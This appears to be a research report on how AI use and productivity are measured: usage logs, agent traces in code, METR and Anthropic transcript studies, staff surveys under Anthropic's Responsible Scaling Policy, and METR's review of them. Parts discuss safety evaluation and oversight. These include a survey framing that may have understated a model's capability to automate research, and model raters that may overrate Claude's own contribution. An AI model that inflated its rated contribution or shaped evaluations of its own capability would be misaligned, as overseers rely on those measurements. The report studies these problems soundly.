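Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's labelling. OpenAI has published its instructions to the model, and Chatterji and colleagues released labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages. Another team could have people label the same messages and measure how often their labels differ from the released ones. They could not check the sampling, because only OpenAI can see which ChatGPT messages its sample contains.

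Anthropic has let outside teams study its data in a pilot that its *Enabling independent research* describes as probably the first of its kind. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used an automated system to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford teams studied ordinary Claude chats, while METR studied sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The teams could ask their own questions, but Anthropic reviewed how they set up their analyses, paid for the runs and excluded business customers' conversations. The teams also couldn't independently check whether the conversations were representative of all use.

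Linking logs to survey answers would be another useful check. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links survey answers to people's use of Claude and finds that their expectations of AI vary with how they use it. Anthropic could use the same link to compare how much people say they use Claude with how much they actually use it.

### What logs do better than surveys

Logs don't depend on memory, so they capture the small requests that people forget to mention. People also can't exaggerate their past use to impress an employer or hide it out of shame. A company can label so many messages that random sampling error is tiny. With 100,000 messages, the 95% margin of error on a work share of 27% would be about 0.3 percentage points before OpenAI adds its privacy noise. Labelling errors can easily be much larger, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce them.

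Logs record when usage changes, which is especially useful to forecasters. Chatterji and colleagues saw messages involving images and other media jump in April 2025, just after ChatGPT gained new image tools, and then settle at a higher level than before. A quarterly survey could have missed the peak, or caught it and led forecasters to expect lasting rapid growth. Logs can also follow the same accounts for years. The earliest ChatGPT users sent fewer messages during 2023 but began sending more again in late 2024. Few of them could have dated that change from memory.

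Daily counts could also help explain sudden changes in survey results, such as the fall in the Real-Time Population Survey's adoption figure between May and August 2026. Weekday message counts from personal and business accounts at the largest AI companies would show whether use fell over the summer and recovered in September.

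## What do code counts and coding-agent transcripts show?

Code counts and transcripts show that AI agents write most of the code at some companies, and that engineers there merge many times as much code as they did in 2024. These records don't measure how much more useful work gets done. To estimate that, researchers have to judge how long the work would have taken without AI, or assume how much the extra code is worth.

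Four measures are common, and they count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Lines or contributions attributed to AI, as a share of the total | Whether AI replaced human work or added to it |
| Commits marked as an agent's | Saved changes that carry an agent's signature | Unsigned use, and how closely a person supervised |
| Code merged per engineer | Code added to the shared codebase, divided by the number of engineers | Whether the extra code is useful |
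| Agent transcripts | Everything the user and the agent wrote in a session | Work outside the session, and how long the task would have taken without AI |

### Traces in public repositories

Coding agents leave traces that earlier AI coding tools didn't. When a developer accepts a line suggested by one of those earlier tools, the saved code looks like any other code. But an agent may sign a commit (a saved set of changes) as co-author, put its name on a branch, or leave a settings file behind. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* reports that between 15% and 19% of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had such traces in October 2025.

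This is a share of projects, not of code, so a project with a single settings file counts as much as one where agents helped write most of the commits. More than 40% of the projects with traces had no marked commits. Developers can switch off the signature that marks a commit, and some instruct their agents never to add it, so an outsider can't tell whether agents wrote nearly everything in those projects or nothing.

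The choice of trace can reverse a comparison between products. Searches in October 2025 found about 2.7 million commits with the usual signature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and only 305 with that of OpenAI's Codex. But 2.1 million branches had Codex's prefix in their names, compared with about 21,000 for Claude. Claude Code looks almost 9,000 times as popular as Codex by commits, but only one hundredth as popular by branches. The main reason is that Codex submits its work as pull requests from named branches, while Claude Code tends to sign commits. If a company changed its agent's default settings, a forecaster who tracked only one kind of trace could mistake the change for a surge or collapse in adoption.

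Acceptance rates have a similar problem. Developers merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of those from GitHub Copilot's agent, but excluding drafts raises Copilot's rate to 93.1%. Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public, while Codex users tend to revise in private before submitting.

Public repositories rarely include the developer's request to the agent or any record of supervision, so a commit looks the same whether the developer merged it unread or spent a day correcting it. Commit counts are also a poor guide to useful output. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, GitHub had about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate.

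### Anthropic's code counts

A company can trace its own code more completely. Anthropic reports that its records attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code launched in February 2025. This figure probably understates AI's share of written code, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated automatically.

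The September figure is higher but less clearly defined. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, which puts Claude's share of code contributions above 90%. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. The difference between 80% and 90% may not reflect any growth over the summer, because Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code, which the May figure leaves out.

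AI's share of code can also overstate the share of programming work it has taken over. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand and now merges 800, of which an agent wrote 640. The agent's share is 80%, yet the engineer could still be writing 160 lines by hand, more than before. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its code instead of typing their own, so Claude has clearly replaced a lot of their coding work, but the 80% alone doesn't prove that.

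The growth in code per engineer is even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus reports that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter averaged more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures measured the same thing, code per engineer would have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising by about 40% in the quarter before.

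Different definitions might explain the jump, but different baselines can't, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. The earlier figure divides merged code by the number of people who had written any code in the previous twelve months. The prospectus refers to "engineers" and to code "contributed", which could mean a smaller group of people and a broader category of code. Forecasters shouldn't join the two figures into one trend unless Anthropic shows that they are comparable.

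Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have one less reason to pad the count. But human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck.

### METR's transcript study

Transcripts contain what was asked for and what the agent produced, so they allow a more direct estimate of time saved. METR's Amy Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff had run in January 2026, and calculated a time savings factor for each person on each day:

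time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

To calculate the numerator, GPT-4o shortened the long transcripts but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then identified which of the user's requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results by hand. Failed or abandoned work counted as zero, as did work that exists only because of AI, such as configuring the agent.

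For the bottom half, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several sessions at the same time.

The windows are a rough measure of working time. If an engineer types requests at 10:00 and 10:06, then reads the agent's code without typing until 10:40, the method counts 10 minutes instead of 40. If the task would have taken two hours by hand, the factor is then 12 instead of 3. The method can also overcount working time, since a request that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

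The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel raises the factor because the work of all of them counts against the same ten minutes. METR's first randomised trial had developers do one task at a time, so it couldn't have captured this gain. But the people who run the most agents may also give them less important work.

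Deng calls the result a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became, for several reasons:

- Some of the work wouldn't have been done without AI. One staff member would have skipped 3.5 of 8 pull requests, which made up about 47% of that person's estimated time without AI.
- The judge tends to assume that a task succeeded if the user left without complaining. It also sees one session at a time, so it can miss work that a later session undid.
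- Staff specialise, and would have done their usual tasks faster than the typical experienced engineer whom the judge had to imagine.
- Few people spend the whole day with Claude Code, and the factor covers only the part that they do.

The bound is soft because AI could help even more with work outside these transcripts, such as tasks done in a chatbot, though Deng doubts this was true of METR's staff.

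### How good is the judge?

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken by hand, and one estimated another eight from the finished code and task descriptions alone. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios rather than differences.

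This level of agreement is good enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but not 2 from 4. The judge also seems biased upward, since it gave a longer time than the human in most of the 34 cases. A more basic problem is that the human figures are also guesses. The check shows that the judge roughly agrees with them, but nobody knows how long those tasks would have taken by hand.

Deng also asked several staff members at the end of the day how many times faster they had worked with Claude Code. All their answers were below the judge's central estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This doesn't conflict with the overestimates in METR's early-2025 trial, because that trial compared developers' answers with recorded working times, while Deng compared staff members' answers with a model's estimate. Staff may have overcorrected for the trial's result, but the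 judge's known tendency to overestimate is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. An estimate based on logs can therefore be more inflated than a self-report.

### Chats and merged code

Anthropic used a similar method on 100,000 conversations from its ordinary chatbot, covering all kinds of work. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken an average of 1.4 hours without AI and that its help cut the time by about 80%, a time savings factor of 5. Here a model estimated both the time without AI and the time with it.

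Anthropic tested the judge better than METR did, using 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the time they spent. Claude saw only each task's title and description. On a logarithmic scale, its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own advance estimates. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were more often too high than too low. METR's figure of 0.83 is higher than both, but it measures agreement with human guesses rather than with recorded times.

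The largest gap in the chat study is the work people do after they close the chat. An 80% time saving cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the answer, the total is 48 minutes, and the speedup falls from a factor of 5 to about 1.9.

This affects forecasts based on the study. Anthropic calculated that if everyone adopted today's AI over ten years, annual US labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points. Because the calculation uses the logarithm of each task's factor, the increase would be about 0.7 points if the true factor were 1.9 instead of 5 for every task.

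Epoch AI adapted METR's method to merged code in its study of the Codex repository. Three models estimated how many hours each pull request would have taken by hand, and the study spread the median estimate over the days the engineer worked on it. In the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of code on 8.2% of their working days, more than anyone could do by hand in a day. The share was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, though that was only two of 101 days, and about 1% in the next two quarters.

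The three models' rankings of the pull requests were almost identical, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98. Their estimates of the hours differed much more, and for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the estimates are double the true hours, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contains only 12, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. The estimates are therefore better evidence for the rise in work than for the number of hours, as long as the models' bias didn't change as the code did.

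| | METR | Anthropic | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 5,305 coding sessions by 7 people | 100,000 chats | Merged code by 41 core contributors |
| Time without AI | Estimated by one model | Estimated by one model | Median of three models' estimates |
| Time with AI | Ten-minute windows with a typed message | Estimated by the same model | Not measured |
| Result | Factor of 1.5 to 13 | Factor of about 5 | 8.2% of days at 24 hours or more |
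| Check on the model | 34 human estimates | 1,000 recorded task times | Agreement between models |

### From faster coding to faster work

Even an accurate time savings factor for coding overstates the gain on a whole job, because engineers also plan, review and attend meetings. Suppose a fixed set of work takes one unit of time before AI, of which a share *c* is coding. If AI makes coding *s* times as fast and changes nothing else, the coding takes *c*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *c*. The old total divided by the new one gives:

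total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

If coding takes half of the time and becomes four times as fast, the total speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6. However fast coding becomes, the total speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of time originally spent on coding. With *c* = 0.5, the limit is 2. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The formula needs coding's share of time before AI, but a survey or log from 2026 gives the share now. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If Claude Code makes coding 4 times faster, the coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, and the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, a total speed-up of 2.5. Coding would have filled 16 of those 20 hours, so the correct value of *c* is 0.8, which also gives 2.5 in the formula.

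| Coding speed-up | Total if coding took half the time before AI | Total if coding takes half the time now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.25x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2.5x |
| 13x | 1.9x | 7x |

The choice hardly matters for the person AI sped up least in METR's study, but for the person it sped up most, the estimate is either 1.9x or 7x. The 7x figure is also only right if coding would have filled 93% of the time without AI. Few people spent that much of their time coding before AI, which suggests that much of the new code is work people wouldn't have done by hand.

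### Kwa's argument from merged code

The formula assumes that people do the same mix of work as before. If coding took half of their time, engineers who kept that mix could at most double their output, including code. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code therefore means the mix has changed a great deal. Estimating the gain then requires assuming how much extra code is worth when other work doesn't grow as fast.

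Kwa makes that assumption with a standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI doesn't help with their other work, the amount of that work stays the same, and multiplying code by *M* multiplies output by *M*^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. An eightfold rise in code then makes a researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. The result depends heavily on β. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the same rise makes them twice as productive.

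Cobb-Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. Kwa tests other values with a more general formula. If the elasticity is low, extra code is nearly useless without more of everything else, but if it is high, code can largely replace other work.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's gain |
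|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The gain barely changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use on its own, researchers move their time to other work, so producing eight times the code requires an enormous speed-up in coding. If extra code is very useful, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up routine code far more than critical code, the gain falls to 2.3x to 2.7x. His central estimate of about 2.5x applies to researchers' own productivity, not the overall pace of research, which also depends on computing power.

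### Objections to the argument

Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The most obvious objection is that AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the version with routine and critical code then gives a gain of 1.8x to 2.1x.

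Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and more than tripled over the next two quarters. This is a good argument if newer models are about as concise as older ones. But Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated as researchers run out of time to read it.

Some of the extra code may also come from low-value Cadillac tasks, such as a tool at METR that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. The economic formula already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the last, but it also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If they write code because it has become fun, the formula overstates the gain.

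These problems compound when combined. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same work, and half of the remaining code is worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the gain under Cobb-Douglas falls to 1.6x. Kwa thinks effects this large are unlikely, and points out that AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, his 2.8x estimate would rise to 3.2x.

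Evidence from other companies favours the sceptics. Chen and Stratton found a 30% rise in lines of code, which Kwa's formula converts into a 14% gain. That is slightly above 12%, the largest increase in finished work that Chen and Stratton's data allow. A slightly lower coding share would remove the conflict, but nothing in the firms' data suggests that the formula is too cautious.

The argument is also much weaker for the newer 45-fold figure. The gain is about the same at different elasticities only when code output has grown about sevenfold or eightfold. With a 45-fold rise, the same formulas give 3.7x at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7x at 1 and 12x at 2. The lowest would require coding to be about 550 times as fast, and even the highest would require it to be 23 times as fast, around the limit of what Kwa considered believable for the second quarter. Unless coding sped up far beyond that limit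 over the summer, either Anthropic's researchers have become more than ten times as productive, or a line of code in the new count is worth much less than one written in 2024.

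## How have staff surveys inside AI companies held up?

Anthropic's staff seem to have been right that AI was speeding up the company's research, but nobody has confirmed the size of the speed-ups they reported. Forecasters who discounted those reports probably expected too little acceleration. Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that its AI couldn't yet replace a researcher, but the survey's design may have made the AI look less capable than staff thought it was.

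### Why Anthropic asks its staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety commitments to what the company's models can do, and one of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

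Anthropic can no longer rely on most of its tests of whether models can do research on their own, because recent models score close to the maximum. For Claude Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Employees can also judge models that the company hasn't released.

### From 1.5x to 12x in fourteen months

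In August 2025, Anthropic asked engineers and researchers about their work with Claude. They reported using it in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* gives the sample as 132 people, plus 53 interviews. Later figures come mostly from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. The LessWrong user wunan started a discussion of the results for Opus 4.5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the latest figure, which comes from Slack polls.

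| Date | Who answered | Model | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude in general | 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Power users | Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | 16 employees | Opus 4.6 | Mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| April 2026 | Employees, with few details published | Mythos Preview | 4x |
| October 2026 | Employees voting with emoji on Slack | Most capable internal model | Average of about 12x |

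These figures don't form a trend, because the people and probably the questions changed from one survey to the next. The mean fell between Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because the earlier survey covered only power users. With 16 respondents, one person can also change the mean substantially. If only one employee gave the highest answer for Opus 4.6, a gain of 700%, removing that answer would cut the mean gain from 152% to about 115%, or from 2.5x to 2.2x.

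The measured growth also depends on the starting point. The excess over unassisted work rose twelvefold by April 2026 if the series starts at 1.25x, as in the AI Futures Project's forecast, but only sixfold if it starts at the August 2025 figure of 1.5x.

Some of the reported gain also comes from extra tasks. In the August 2025 survey, staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with.

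### A survey that may have understated the AI

The survey on Opus 4.6 was also meant to find out whether the model could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for one within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could. METR found several problems with how the company reached that result.

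The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they each saw a 40% chance of automating the job or thought it impossible. A 40% chance would be alarming, so the answers couldn't support a claim that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a safety level in Anthropic's policy), and staff read in the opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but thinks this framing could have led staff to understate what the model could do.

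Five of the 16 people initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them again and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't contact the people who had given the reassuring answer again. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but points out that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than on a form.

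Checking only one kind of answer can bias a result even if every correction is right. Suppose two of the five had misread the question and really thought the chance was low, while three of the other eleven had misread it and really thought the chance was high. The true number of worried employees would be six. The original survey would show five, and the follow-up would reduce that to three.

One of the five did not answer the question a second time, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative response. It would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised version.

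METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. The survey's conclusion was probably correct, even though the survey wasn't good evidence for it.

Even a well-designed question about replacing researchers could miss the danger, because AI could make progress much faster without fully automating research. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction of research.

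The 16 staff surveyed may have overstated how much Opus 4.6 helped them, which is the usual worry about self-reported uplift, but understated how close it was to replacing a colleague. A forecaster therefore can't apply the same correction to every answer in a survey.

### How to ask better questions

METR recommends neutral wording and either a lowest answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or a field where people can enter any percentage. It also recommends larger samples and a clear account of what access participants had to the model and for how long. Employees may be especially bad at judging what a model they have barely used could do with better tools. METR had earlier advised asking managers as well as individual staff (ClawdBytes, 2026).

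Surveying more staff would stop one enthusiast from moving the mean, but it wouldn't correct the bias from a leading question. METR therefore also suggests tracking measures that don't depend on opinion, such as research spending and how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research would rather survey employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means than an unbiased sample of all staff. Their answers would be easier to interpret, but people interested enough in AI forecasting to have thought about this may also share strong views about AI. Ideally, he would have a third party survey employees, managers and leaders at several companies in the same way.

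He also wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, because "4x more productive" can mean at least three things:

- Staff would get as much done without AI if they did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- The company would get as much done without AI if it had four times as many similar employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

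The first is worth much more than the second, since four people rarely get four times as much done as one. The third can be high just because staff now choose tasks that suit AI. Outsiders can't tell which of these the 4x figure is closest to without the wording of the Mythos question.

### METR's November assessment

In the autumn of 2026, METR had a chance to compare staff impressions with company data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week project in which METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

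The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
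| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising |

Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. A slow period before October 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper. The 1.4x figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, and progress on open-ended work may differ.

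METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

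Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

METR's assessment isn't fully independent of staff opinion either. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed employee surveys, among other material. The benchmark trend doesn't depend on what staff believe, but the 80% is a judgement that interviews and surveys could have influenced. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

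### Why staff speed and the pace of progress differ

A researcher who works twelve times as fast doesn't make a company's models improve twelve times as fast. Experiments still need computing power, and some of the improvement comes from training larger models rather than from better ideas. Greenblatt combines these factors in a simple formula:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × *s*^0.55 + 1/3

Here *s* is how many times faster staff do everything. The one-third is the part of progress that comes from larger training runs, which Greenblatt assumes faster staff don't affect. The other two-thirds comes from better algorithms. The exponent of 0.55 means that finding them depends slightly more on staff time than on computing power for experiments, which the formula holds fixed.

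Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

| Staff speed-up | Pace with exponent 0.3 | Pace with exponent 0.55 | Pace with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 12x | 1.7x | 2.9x | 4.1x |

METR's main interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is compatible with a staff speed-up of 4x if the exponent is 0.55 or 0.7, and with 12x if the exponent is 0.3. The benchmark trend therefore can't show which staff figure is more accurate.

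In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt's formula gives only 5.3x, and its exponent would have to be about 0.25 to give 40x. Kwa points out that individual researchers could be more than twice as productive even if overall research uplift was "well short of" 2x, as Anthropic claims in the card.

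Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, uses the pace of progress to estimate how much faster staff must be working. If models improve twice as fast and training compute isn't responsible, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. If staff time and experiments matter equally, staff must be working at the square of that, or four to nine times their old speed. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so staff must keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that they now need to be about ten times as fast.

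Cotra finds this estimate surprisingly close to the 12x from the Slack polls, but stresses that it is very uncertain. The polls asked staff about their own work with the newest internal model in October, while the benchmark trend covers a year in which they mostly used weaker models. Some staff may also have been thinking only of their coding when they voted.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to staff productivity, such as a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

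### How the sceptics fared

Many forecasters distrusted Anthropic's surveys from the start. When the figures for Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected they were inflated, but added that if they were right, even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. In wunan's discussion, one commenter said they would be surprised if the true gain were above 50%. Another estimated about a 20% chance that AI was at least doubling Anthropic's coding productivity.

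The commenters' main reason was that developers in METR's early-2025 trial hadn't noticed AI was slowing them down. One participant objected that most of those developers had little practice with the tools, while Anthropic's staff used them constantly and had probably become better judges. The reply was that Anthropic's staff are also likely to overrate their own company's models. Both points are reasonable, and the trial can't settle the matter because it tested different people with weaker AI.

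Greenblatt thought the 4x figure for Mythos Preview was very unlikely to mean that staff did everything four times as fast, and guessed 1.55x instead. The formula converts his guess to a pace of about 1.2x, which is within the 1.15x to 1.3x speed-up that, according to Mowshowitz, he expected for 2026. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

METR's central estimate and its entire main confidence interval are well above Greenblatt's range. But the range is still possible, since some of METR's alternative analyses go as low as 1.1x and METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x.

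Working backwards through Greenblatt's formula suggests that he discounted the staff reports too heavily. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7x. That requires a staff speed-up of 3.8x, close to the 4x that he doubted. With the other two exponents, the required speed-up is 2.8x or 11x. Even if the true acceleration was only 1.4x, the formula implies that AI made staff about twice as fast. The near match with 4x could be a coincidence, but 1.55x looks too low in all these cases.

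Greenblatt, who discounted the 4x figure, expected AI to be able to automate coding in about four years, but wrote that he would cut this to about 1.3 years if he came to believe the figure.

Anthropic's public estimate was also cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

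METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

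### Asking models instead of staff

Anthropic now also has AI models rate how much of its research Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of the research in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

This measure avoids relying on employees' memory or enthusiasm, but its results depend on what the models classify as leading. Like the model estimates in Epoch AI's study of merged code, these ratings could be more reliable for detecting a rise than for measuring the level. The raters are also Anthropic's own models, so they could share a tendency to overrate Claude's contribution.

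The 26% can't be converted directly into a staff speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work alone and gave no help with the rest, people would finish all the work about 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumption, a 12x uplift would require Claude to do 92% of the work. But Claude also helps with research that people lead, and people spend time supervising research that Claude leads, so the 26% and the 12x could both be accurate.

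Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by the end of the year. These dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The next table takes the February share as 1% and shows when Claude would lead half of the work.

| Assumption | Claude leads half of the work |
|---|---|
| Share follows an S-curve | October 2026 |
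| Share rises in a straight line | February 2027 |
| Straight line, but the true shares are half the rated ones | February 2028 |

The first two rows use the same data but give dates four months apart. Overly generous ratings would make a bigger difference, since halving both shares delays the straight-line date by a year.

None of these curves allows for the remaining work being harder to hand over to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Claude's share could therefore rise quickly through the easier research and then slow well before full automation.

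## How should a forecaster weight self-reports against telemetry?

Forecasters should first correct each source for its expected bias, then give more weight to whichever source is less uncertain after the correction. The correction usually changes the answer more than the weights do. Medical researchers and physicists long ago worked out fairly simple formulas for combining imperfect measurements, but nobody has measured several of the numbers a forecaster needs to put into them.

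### Correcting a yes-or-no answer

A survey that asks whether people use AI can go wrong in two ways, because some users say no and some non-users say yes. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests and describe it with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true users who say yes, and specificity is the share of true non-users who say no. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which dates from 1978:

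true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 45% of workers say they use AI, as in the survey by Lazer and colleagues, and assume a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is then (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 50%. In a group of 1,000 workers, 500 would use AI and 425 of them would say so. Of the 500 non-users, 25 would say yes by mistake, bringing the total to 450, or 45%.

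Small changes in the assumed error rates move the answer by several percentage points.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share when 45% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 44% |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 57% |

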